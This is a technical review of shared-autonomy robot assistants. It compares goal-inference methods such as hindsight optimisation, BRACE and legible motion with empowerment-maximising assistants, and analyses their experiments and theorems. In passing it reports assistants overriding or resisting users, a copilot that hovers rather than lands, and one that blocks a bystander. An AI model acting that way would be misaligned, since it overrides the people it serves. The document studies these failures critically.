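The feeding robot in Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used a camera to find bites of food on a plate. The camera was sometimes slightly wrong, and when people tried to steer the fork to the real bite, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong position.

The robot would have done this even if it had been certain which bite the person wanted, although it looks like a hedge between bites. Suppose the camera places a bite 1 cm to the left of its true position. The robot considers only the points the camera found as possible goals, so it can't conclude that the bite is 1 cm further right. At most, it can interpret a push to the right as a sign that the person wants a different bite. Hedging more or committing earlier wouldn't solve this.

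Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect such corrections and reduce its help. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* includes a rule of this kind, under which the robot returns full control if the person's steering points more than 90 degrees away from its suggested movement for every candidate goal. With a plate of food, this would work only if no other bite lay in the direction the person was steering.

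### Help that resists, and help that interrupts

The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (September 2026) is a *particle filter*, which tracks something unknown by keeping a changing set of guesses. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven. The person's steering then makes each goal more or less probable, and the model proposes new goals as the scene changes.

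Twelve people used it for tabletop tasks and compared it with three alternatives. The first was the joystick alone. The second, from *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), blends the person's steering with the actions of a pretrained robot model. The third, from *Casper* (2025), guesses the task from a short stretch of steering and does the task by itself once it has confirmed the guess.

Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the particle filter, and the other preferred the joystick alone. Eight ranked SAPS last. Participants complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

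SAPS apparently resisted participants because its movements differed from the ones they wanted. Uncertainty about the task can't have been the cause, because participants had told it their goal out loud. In their own 14-person study, Zhou and colleagues found that SAPS succeeded in up to 77.4% of trials on a real robot, compared with 34.5% for the joystick alone and 8.3% for the robot alone. People who fail two times in three without help may gain a lot from a robot, even if it sometimes resists them. In the later study, people did about as well with the joystick alone as with the particle filter, so they had less reason to put up with resistance.

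Resistance can also build up as a robot grows more confident about the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes how help can confine a robot arm to a region around the most likely goal. In the paper's system, the robot learns what each joystick movement should make the arm do. Its training rewards it for keeping some joystick movement that leads towards each candidate goal, even when it strongly favours one. The person can then still reject a goal after the robot commits to it.

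Casper interrupts people because it commits to one goal too early, when waiting for more information would still be worth the delay, whereas obstruction comes from spreading help over several goals. In the comparison study, people had to override the robot until it predicted the right goal, so their tasks took longer. However, *Casper* reports that its own users were more satisfied with it, and had a lower mental load, than with the systems it was compared with. The same policy of taking over may therefore work well when the predictions are good.

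A robot that hedges can also end up at the wrong object. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, had a program search for bottle positions and joystick inputs that would make hindsight optimisation fail in simulation. As expected, the robot sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the steering was very noisy. But with one bottle behind the other, it could fail to reach the right bottle even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, possibly because the robot assigns a higher probability to any object the hand stays close to. A hand on its way to the back bottle has to pass the front one, which could make the robot treat the front bottle as the goal.

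The particle filter study also has limits. Success rates and total times were similar to those with the joystick, so the particle filter's main benefit was that people spent less time steering. On unfamiliar tasks, the particle filter reached a 100% success rate by the third attempt, while SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. But participants repeated these tasks only with the particle filter, and on the first attempt they had to steer the robot through the whole task themselves.

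### How much control the robot takes

Most of these systems blend the person's movement with the robot's, so the robot's share of the control determines how easily the person can overrule the robot. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, that share is at most 0.1.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot has a 0.4 share of control while its confidence in the leading goal is below 0.6. Above that level, its share rises with its confidence and its closeness to the goal, up to 0.8. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, even when its confidence is low.

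BRACE, the system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (January 2026), uses a neural network that learns from experience how much control the robot should take, given its belief about the person's goal, its position and any nearby obstacles. The robot is meant to help less as the entropy, or uncertainty, of its belief rises. In a test where 12 people steered a cursor to targets, the robot's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a trial, when the goal was least clear, and rose to 0.74 as its confidence grew.

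The last column of this table shows what happens if a confident robot is wrong and the person steers in exactly the opposite direction at the same speed.

| System | Robot's share when unsure | Robot's share when confident | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* | 0 | 0.1 | 80% of full speed, the person's way |
| BRACE | 0.28 | 0.74 | 48% of full speed, the robot's way |
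| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% of full speed, the robot's way |

When the robot's share of control is above one half, the person can't turn it around by steering alone and has to keep pushing until its belief changes. This can take a long time because, as Aronson and Short show, steady steering towards one goal makes such a robot's confidence in that goal grow without limit, which also causes trouble for people who switch goals midway.

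The particle filter avoids this by capping its belief in any goal at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Help stops when the belief falls to 0.8, or 4 to 1, so the robot withdraws once the person's steering is about five times as likely under the other goals as under the favored one. Without the cap, if the belief had reached 0.999, the steering would have to be about 250 times as likely.

### What BRACE's results show

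People using BRACE reached the target in 98.3% of trials, compared with 72.1% without help, and took 3.3 seconds instead of 8.4. When they set the amount of help themselves, they succeeded in 86.8% of trials and took 4.5 seconds. With an earlier system that steps in only when its action seems better than the person's, they succeeded in 92.5% of trials and took 5.1 seconds.

The belief contributed to these results. When the researchers gave every goal equal probability instead, the success rate fell by 7.4% and tasks took 26.9% longer. In tests with many possible targets, using the whole belief also worked better than using only the most likely goal.

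It is harder to conclude from BRACE that a robot should help little when it is unsure. BRACE's training subtracts points for any help, and more points for help far from a target. Near the predicted target, it adds points for help in proportion to the robot's confidence. Each trial starts far from the targets, when the goal is also least clear, so BRACE would probably have learned to start with little help even if early help had been useful. Without the penalty, however, BRACE helped too much and performed worse.

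### When one action serves every goal

The paper also gives a theorem for its rule. Let $\gamma$ be the robot's share of control and $U_g(\gamma)$ the value of that share to a person whose goal is $g$. The best share is

$$\gamma^* = \arg\max_{\gamma} \sum_g b(g)\,U_g(\gamma),$$

and the theorem states that $\gamma^*$ falls whenever the entropy of the belief $b$ rises. It assumes that each $U_g$ is smooth and curves downwards around the best share, that help becomes more valuable as obstacles close in, and that beliefs can be ordered from spread out to concentrated.

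These assumptions allow a case in which one action serves every goal. All the functions $U_g$ are then the same, so their average doesn't depend on the belief. The best share therefore doesn't change with entropy, which contradicts the theorem.

The full proof avoids this by adding an assumption, called "Expert Efficiency", that a little more help is worth more for the true goal than on average across all the goals. The assumption fails if one action serves every goal equally, because the two values are then equal.

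The proof can also fail in ordinary cases, because it scores each goal using the robot's best movement for that goal, although the arm can only make one movement at a time. Suppose the hand is halfway between the cup and the bowl, and the person steers perfectly towards the cup, so more help towards the cup adds nothing. The proof still scores the bowl as if the robot were helping towards the bowl, where more help would make a large difference. The average is then higher than the value for the true goal, which is the reverse of what the proof requires.

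The rule still makes sense for a robot that helps with a single predicted goal, because the less sure it is of its prediction, the more likely its help is to be wrong. A robot that spreads its help over several goals can do better by considering how much the next movement differs between the likely ones. Two equally likely goals always have an entropy of one bit, but the best help spread over both is zero when the hand is halfway between the cup and the bowl, and almost full strength when the goals are two bites close together on a distant plate.

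In the feeding study, the hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards, which came at the start and was the same for every bite. Users of the hedging robot said that early help with this was the most useful. One person who used the blending robot, which waited for a confident prediction, complained that "most of the hard work was done by me". Giving the least help when the goal is least clear would mean giving the least help at the start, when these people most wanted it.

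### Showing the person what the robot has inferred

A robot can also reduce the damage from a wrong guess by showing the person its guess. In the two-meal example, a wrong start loses 8 and the threshold for committing is 0.875. If the cook can see which dish the robot has chosen and stop it early, a wrong start might lose only 4. The threshold then falls to 0.75, so the robot can start sooner.

Liu and colleagues have the robot show its guess through the way it moves. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to one looks like the shortest path to the other. Their robot therefore favours movements that score highly on

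$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid g^*)}{\max_{g \neq g^*} \pi(a \mid g)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid g)$ is the probability that a person with the goal $g$ would make the movement $a$, and $g^*$ is the robot's leading guess. The score is high when the movement would be much less likely for any other goal. The robot adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to a measure of progress towards the goal, so it may swing to one side before it closes in.

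In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked participants which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary help, participants were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. With a medium weight on clear movement they were right 96% of the time, and with a high weight 99%. Their average rating of how well they worked with the robot rose from 4.25 out of 10 with ordinary help to 7 with the medium weight. The high weight did not raise the rating further, and some people found it too assertive.

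Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Clearer movement increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds but reduced joystick effort by 27%. The detour slows the person down, as a hedge does, but it informs the person instead of the robot, so people could see that the robot had understood them and stop steering sooner. That may well be worth an extra second for someone with a motor impairment.

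The study did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then make the wrong guess more noticeable and harder to ignore. With a robot share of 0.8, as in the table, the arm could keep moving towards the wrong box even if the person recognised the error at once.

A robot can also state its guess. In Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 people used a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The robot gave no feedback, displayed its guess on a screen, or spoke it aloud. Some versions of the feedback gave only the leading guess, and others included the alternatives with their probabilities.

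Every kind of feedback increased the share of time the robot's guess about the person's goal was right, and reduced how often that guess changed. The robot inferred goals the same way throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered once they knew its guess. Showing them the alternatives as well did not consistently help further.

Feedback significantly increased trust only in the more cluttered recycling task, when the screen showed just the leading guess. For that task, 48% of participants preferred this simple display and 16% preferred the one with probabilities. For the shelves, 52% preferred the probabilities and 24% the simple display. Few people liked hearing the probabilities read aloud, and one found it so distracting that they couldn't concentrate on the task.

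## Assistants that maximise a person's options: methods and experiments

The robots in the last two sections all estimate what the person wants. In Du and colleagues' method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), the assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment. One experiment with AvE measures how much longer people take to reach a goal when the assistant does not try to infer it.

### The reward and a cheaper substitute

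AvE trains an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward is

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, $R_{\text{original}}$ covers the assistant's other objectives, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the person's empowerment.

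On a small grid, the assistant can estimate empowerment by simulating many sequences of moves and counting the different states they lead to. This doesn't work for a moving vehicle, because almost no two simulations end in the same state. Other ways of estimating empowerment are too slow to use while a person is at the controls. Du and colleagues therefore use a proxy. The assistant runs a few random simulations from the current state and calculates the variance of the end states, which measures how widely they are spread. For a pendulum, both the proxy and true empowerment are highest when it is balanced upright.

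The proxy can still rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose one person can reach only the two ends of a corridor, at 0 and 10 metres, while another can stop at any whole metre from 0 to 10. If each person is equally likely to stop at any of the positions they can reach, the variance is 25 for the first person and 10 for the second. But the first has one bit of empowerment and the second has 3.46 bits.

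The proxy also counts outcomes that arise by chance as if the person controlled them. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues gave the example of a wheelchair that can cross a street at a pedestrian crossing or in the middle of traffic. The crossing almost always leads to the other side, whereas the traffic could lead to many different outcomes, so the proxy might score the traffic higher. True empowerment subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the person's action is known, so variety due to chance doesn't raise it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes equal noise in every state.

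### What hedging costs on a grid

In the first experiment, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The person always tries to move straight towards a goal square. The assistant can move the blocks and can see where the blocks and the person are, but it doesn't know the goal. In one version, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the person in the centre.

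Du and colleagues compared AvE with an assistant that infers the goal from the person's movements, and ran 100 trials of each method with random goals. A trial failed if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
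| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Maximises the proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

The average number of steps leaves out failed trials, which is why the assistant that treats every square as a candidate looks so fast in the centre, although half of its trials failed. This doesn't affect the comparison between empowerment, correct goal inference and the assistant that was told the goal, because all three always succeeded.

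When the person was in the centre, an assistant that maximised empowerment took 2.89 steps longer than one that knew the goal. An assistant that inferred the goal from a correct list of possible goals took 0.66 steps longer than the one that knew it. So a little under a quarter of the first assistant's delay came from not knowing the goal at the start, and the rest came from not trying to infer it. When the person was in the corner, the total delay was 1.14 steps and the proportions were almost the same.

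Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then walked up to the block and waited. By placing the block, the assistant had cut off further evidence about where the goal was, so it left the block there until the trial ran out of time. An assistant that took waiting as a sign of a blocked path might have recovered. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would also have worked, because moving the block away gives the person another square to reach.

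Which method is better depends on how often the list of candidates is wrong and how bad a failure is. Suppose the person is in the centre, the list has two candidates, and a failure is as bad as taking 20 steps. Goal inference is as bad as taking 2.57 steps when the list is right and 10.8 when it is wrong. Maximising empowerment is better only if the list is wrong more than 27% of the time. If a failure is as bad as taking the full 1,000 steps, maximising empowerment is better even if the list is wrong only once in 200 trials.

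### A copilot that wouldn't land

The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags are in a different place each time, and most people find the game very hard. Du and colleagues gave players a copilot, a program that can replace a player's input when it expects another action to work much better.

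The copilot has no data on where the flags are, but it has access to the player's last 20 inputs. It was trained with a reward for landing in the right place. A second version's reward also included the proxy for empowerment, calculated from ten random simulations and given a weight of 0.001.

How much the empowerment copilot helped simulated players depended on the kind of mistakes they made. A player that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 8.5% of games with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. But for a player that tended to repeat its previous action, the figures were 38.4% and 37.3%.

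Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. Their average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. When asked whether the copilot had made parts of the task easier, they rated their agreement at 5.55 out of 7 for the ordinary copilot and 6.4 for the empowerment copilot. They also reported more control over the lander with the empowerment copilot, but this difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Participants said the empowerment copilot kept the lander steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters.

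Both copilots received a reward for landing, so the study shows the benefit of adding a small reward for options to that reward. It doesn't test an assistant that only maximises options. The copilot could also have inferred the player's goal by using their recent inputs to work out where the flags were. One of the paper's reviewers described the set-up as a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance.

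When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Random simulations that start high above the ground end in many different places. Near the ground, the surface limits where the craft can go, so the end points are closer together and the proxy for empowerment is lower. Landing therefore reduces the empowerment part of the reward, and the weight on that part determines whether the copilot lands at all.

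Uncertainty about the goal can't justify the copilot's hovering. The copilot didn't know where the player wanted to land, but every possible goal was on the ground. An assistant hedging between landing sites would still have descended, just as a robot hand moves forward when a cup and a bowl are both ahead of it. Hovering kept many positions within reach, but the player didn't want to end up anywhere in the air.

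Another reviewer noted that in both experiments, having more reachable states directly increases the chance of reaching the goal. A harder test would put the goal inside a narrow tunnel, where a person has to give up options to reach it.

### Measuring what people actually do

AvE is based on what a person could do, but several later methods measure how much difference the person's actual behaviour makes. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the first quantity *potential empowerment* and the second *effective empowerment*. In their example, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak of a mountain and stays there, because many trails begin at the peak. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment goes down a different trail depending on which skill they are practising.

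*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to maximise the effective empowerment of a person. The quantity is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ describe how the person and the robot behave, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives less weight to later times. As before, $I$ is the amount of information that the action carries about the future state.

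A cook can reach for either oats or yoghurt, and each leads to a different breakfast. The cook's potential empowerment is one bit as long as both are available. Their effective empowerment is also one bit if they choose each equally often, but it falls to 0.47 bits if they choose yoghurt 90% of the time and to zero if they always choose it. The paper presents this dependence on actual behaviour as an advantage, because it directs help towards states people want to reach and away from those they never visit. But it also means that a cook who has decided on yoghurt has less effective empowerment than one who is still undecided.

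Calculating this directly would require knowing how the person behaves in every situation. The paper uses *contrastive learning* instead, which trains a neural network to tell which later state followed from a given situation. The network learns three representations, each a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes the current state together with the robot's and the person's actions.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ leaves out the person's action.
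- $\psi(s^+)$ describes a later state.

Training makes the first two match the later state that really followed, and makes them match later states from other moments less well. The robot's reward is then

$$r = \bigl(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\bigr)^{\top} \psi(s^+).$$

This estimates how much more likely the later state was given what the person did. For example, if knowing the person's action raises the probability of that state from 1/4 to 1/2, the estimate is one bit, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The paper also proves a theorem linking effective empowerment to how well people do on average across many possible goals.

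*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a simpler measure: the number or variety of states that another agent reaches within a few steps, given how it behaves. The assistant can estimate this by watching the other agent, whereas AvE needs a simulator. In one test, the assistant must hold a door open by standing on a switch so that the other agent can reach an apple. Overall, assistants trained with this measure did about as well as assistants trained directly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In some cases, however, maximising the other agent's choice led to worse behaviour.

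### Blocks and kitchens

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested its method on a version of the block experiment with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, the method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. AvE's perfect success rate in the original experiment therefore doesn't carry over to more crowded grids.

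The paper also used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. A computer player trained by imitation took the place of the person, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
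| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment had the highest score in every kitchen. But the assistant that inferred the person's reward did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so it was a weak comparison. An assistant with a good method of inferring goals might have done better. The table also has no score for an assistant that was told the goal, so unlike the original block experiment, it doesn't show how much hedging reduces performance.

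In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion into an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was already nearly full. It did this because adding the onion gave the partner's action a larger effect on what happened later. It had no belief about the partner's plan, although it seemed to be committing to it. Whether this is good help depends on why the partner chose the empty pot. If they hadn't noticed the other one, finishing the nearly full pot might have been more useful.

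The paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently from these simulated ones. It also warns that maximising empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits what else they can do. Having a child, for instance, limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one.

### Newer measures and tests

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by their chances of reaching different goals. If $V(s, g)$ is the probability that the person reaches the goal $g$ from the state $s$, their power in bits is

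$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s, g)^2.$$

Squaring the probabilities favours goals that the person can reach reliably. Someone who can reach either of two outcomes with certainty has one bit of power, while someone who has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four outcomes they choose has zero bits.

One experiment used a grid where a locked door separates a simulated person from their goal. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so the person could get through. Every goal beyond the door requires the same help, so the robot didn't need to know which one the person had. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of steps without knowing the person's goal, but it doesn't test what happens when helping with one goal makes another harder to reach.

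Heitzig and Potham also analyse how many options such a robot would offer. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. Theirs assumes that people make more mistakes when they have more options. If $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses, the best number of options is about

$$k \approx e^{\beta} - 1.$$

For someone with $\beta = 2$, who picks the right one of two options 88% of the time, this is about six. But with six options, that person gets what they want only about 60% of the time. The robot still offers six because its objective rewards covering a wider range of goals. If the person's goal were known, the robot could offer that option alone and the person would always get it.

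A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, considers a robot that has to decide how often to ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command. Suppose the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving a command and when confirming it. If they fail to confirm a command, they start again, and each step of delay makes the outcome worth 1% less. On a scale where 1 is getting what they want immediately, the average outcome is worth 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot should ask once and then obey.

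In this model, the robot hedges at first because the command may have been a slip. It eventually obeys because the person couldn't reach their goals at all if it never carried out their commands. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment has no reason to ask, because it doesn't take human error into account. These results come from small mathematical examples, and neither paper tested them with people.

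Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one person on 400 randomly generated grids shared with a bystander. The assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. In one grid, an assistant that could push and pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the person it was helping started to move that way.

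That assistant barely obstructed the person it served, since it moved when they needed to pass, but it blocked the bystander until then. It may have waited because Yang and colleagues' calculation of empowerment covers only the next three steps. When the person was farther away, the gap would not affect the calculation, so the assistant would have no reason to clear it in advance. The person might then have to slow down while the assistant moved. The behaviour did not appear consistently when Yang and colleagues repeated the training.

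People have also tested a newer assistant based on empowerment, which writes only the predictable parts of a program. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 18 programmers preferred it to a baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

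## Why counting options gives no signal to commit

An assistant that maximises a person's options can be very helpful when it clears a path, but the same objective made a copilot hover instead of landing. The two-meal example shows why. Before the helper starts cooking, the person can still have either meal, so their options amount to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Once the helper has started a meal, only that one is left, which amounts to $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Starting either meal therefore loses one bit, whichever one the person wants.

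The table shows how much better it is to wait one round and learn the goal than to start the likelier meal now, measured first by how well the person does and then by the number of options.

| Belief in the likelier meal | Advantage of waiting, to the person | Advantage of waiting, by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 bit |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 bit |
| 0.875 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | −0.6 | 1 bit |
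| 1 | −1 | 1 bit |

The two columns differ because the helper's belief enters only one of the calculations. Write $b(g)$ for the belief in goal $g$, $u(a,g)$ for what the act $a$ is worth to someone with that goal, and $s_a$ for the state that the act leads to. An assistant that infers goals and one that counts options choose, respectively,

$$\arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\,u(a,g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_a \mathfrak{E}(s_a).$$

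The second expression doesn't contain $b$, so if waiting has the highest count at one belief, it has the highest count at every belief, including certainty.

Adding a penalty for delay doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose the helper values each bit at $c$ and subtracts 1 for each round of delay. If $c$ is above 1, it waits even when it knows the goal. If $c$ is below 1, it starts a meal immediately even at a belief of 0.5, when waiting would gain the person 3. No value of $c$ makes it wait when its belief is below 0.875 and start when its belief is above that.

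The count does change if the person throws away the oats. A parfait is then the only meal left, so starting it no longer loses a bit, but it doesn't gain one either. The same happens if the person has to leave at eight and this is the last chance to start cooking. The right meal, the wrong meal and no meal then each leave one possible outcome, so they all score zero.

An assistant that only counts options also can't tell which goal to help with. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person to use, and two others lead to the same place. The robot opens the remaining door and one of those two, so the person can reach both places. This is sensible, since opening one door does not close another. But if the robot could open only one door, each place would add the same amount to the count, and the robot would have no reason to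 choose the right door even if the person had told it where they were going.

### A theorem that links empowerment to reward

The best formal argument that empowerment serves people's goals is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It concerns effective empowerment, which measures the influence of what the person actually does. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the person's effective empowerment and $\mathcal{J}$ the reward they get, averaged over all the goals they might have. The theorem states that, over a long enough horizon,

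$$\mathcal{J} \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. Doubling effective empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed average reward by about 41%.

The theorem assumes that the person's rewards are spread uniformly over the possible outcomes. With two meals, and leaving out some constants, oatmeal is worth $w$ and a parfait $1-w$, where $w$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A helper that lets the person choose gives them the better meal, which is worth 0.75 on average, while a helper that always makes the same meal gives them an average of 0.5, so having the choice adds 0.25. If the helper then learns that $w$ is 0.1, it can make a parfait, which is worth 0.9. Letting the person choose would also give them 0.9, so the choice no longer adds anything.

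The uniform assumption precisely describes a helper that knows nothing about the goal. According to the paper, the argument also works for other distributions of rewards, but it then needs a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. An assistant could calculate that term only if it had some belief about goals.

Over a very long horizon, a single action has almost no direct effect on where a person ends up. What they reach for this morning has little influence on their breakfast in a year, but it is evidence of their tastes, which will still matter then. The proof uses this to show that, in the limit, effective empowerment is at most the information that the person's actions carry about their reward. If the reward is already known, their actions carry no information about it, so the limit of effective empowerment is zero whatever the assistant does. The theorem then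 guarantees only that the average reward is at least zero, which the paper already assumes.

This step also requires that the distant future does not depend on the present state. That is reasonable for breakfast, since there will be another one tomorrow, but it excludes choices that a person can never undo, for which keeping options open matters most.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem is about average reward. Suppose an assistant makes nine out of ten possible goals easy to reach and the tenth impossible. If each goal is worth 1, the average reward is 0.9, but someone with the tenth goal gets nothing. The paper suggests that the distribution of rewards could describe a population of people with different goals. On that reading, the theorem is useful to the designer of a public building, who has to serve everyone at once, but much less useful to an assistant helping one person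 who has asked for a parfait.

### Influence that serves no goal

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a more general relationship between what people can influence and what they can attain. They treat the person's goal $G$ as a message, the person's actions $A$ as the signal that carries it, and the resulting sequence of states $\xi$ as what arrives at the other end. They then show that

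$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

It is easiest to read this from the left:

- $B$ is a number of bits calculated from how reliably the person would attain each candidate goal if they tried. With two goals that they would each attain 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits.
- $I(G;\xi \mid s)$ is *goal revelation*, the amount an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. It is at least $B$ because, if people reliably get what they want, one can tell what they wanted from what they got.
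- $I(A \to \xi \mid s)$ is the influence that the person's actual behaviour has on what happens. Goal revelation can't be larger, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.
- $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is empowerment, the most influence that any behaviour could have.

High attainment therefore guarantees high empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about the other three. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an environment we can picture as a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to get into one of the rooms. At each of three steps, they can try to enter a room, flip a switch, or wait. The robot can either unlock the rooms and disable the switches, or lock the rooms and enable the switches.

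If the robot enables the switches, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step, because trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. This gives $8^3 = 512$ sequences, or 9 bits. If the robot unlocks the rooms, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. This gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore enables the switches and keeps every room locked. It would make the same choice with only two switches, since $3^3 = 27$ is more than 13.

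The choice among four rooms accounts for only 2 bits of the unlocked rooms' score, and the other 1.70 bits come from being able to enter later or not at all. The robot would still prefer the switches if the score counted only the final state, because three steps can leave the board in 64 different positions (6 bits), while the person can end up in only five places (2.32 bits).

The next table gives the four quantities for this building. The first two rows are the paper's example, and the others follow from its definitions.

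| Situation | Empowerment | Influence of actual behaviour | Goal revelation | Attains the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms unlocked, person walks to the one they want | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Switches enabled, person keeps trying the door | 9 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Switches enabled, person flips them at random | 9 | 9 | 0 | Never |
| Rooms unlocked, but each door leads to a different wrong room | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | Never |
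| Rooms unlocked, robot already knows which one the person wants | 3.70 | 0 | 0 | Always |

The second, third and fourth rows show that each quantity can be large while the next one down is zero. In the fourth row, an observer who knows how the doors are mixed up can tell exactly which room the person wanted, even though the person never gets into it. Goal revelation is the same as it would be with working doors, because swapping the labels on the goals doesn't change how much information the outcome carries. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would therefore have no reason to repair the doors.

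In the last row, the goal is already known. The person gets what they want every time, and there is nothing left to learn about their goal. Goal revelation and the influence of their behaviour therefore both fall to zero, but empowerment stays at 3.70 bits. The guarantee that goal revelation is at least $B$ doesn't apply here because it assumes that all the candidate goals are equally likely. Like the reward theorem, it describes an observer who doesn't yet know the goal.

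The researchers built the switchboard as an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often counting options goes wrong. They also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five possible outcomes. In 57.8% of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. The disagreements were usually small. On average, the state with the most goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the others. Counting options seems to be a decent guide when nobody knows the goal and people could plausibly want any of the outcomes.

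But those simulations left out the main problem, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, because every outcome was a candidate goal. Real environments contain many differences that nobody cares about. People want a clean room but don't care where each particle of dust is. The longer the horizon, the more such differences there are to count. With ten steps instead of three, the switches are worth 30 bits and the unlocked rooms 5.36.

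### Goals that require giving up options

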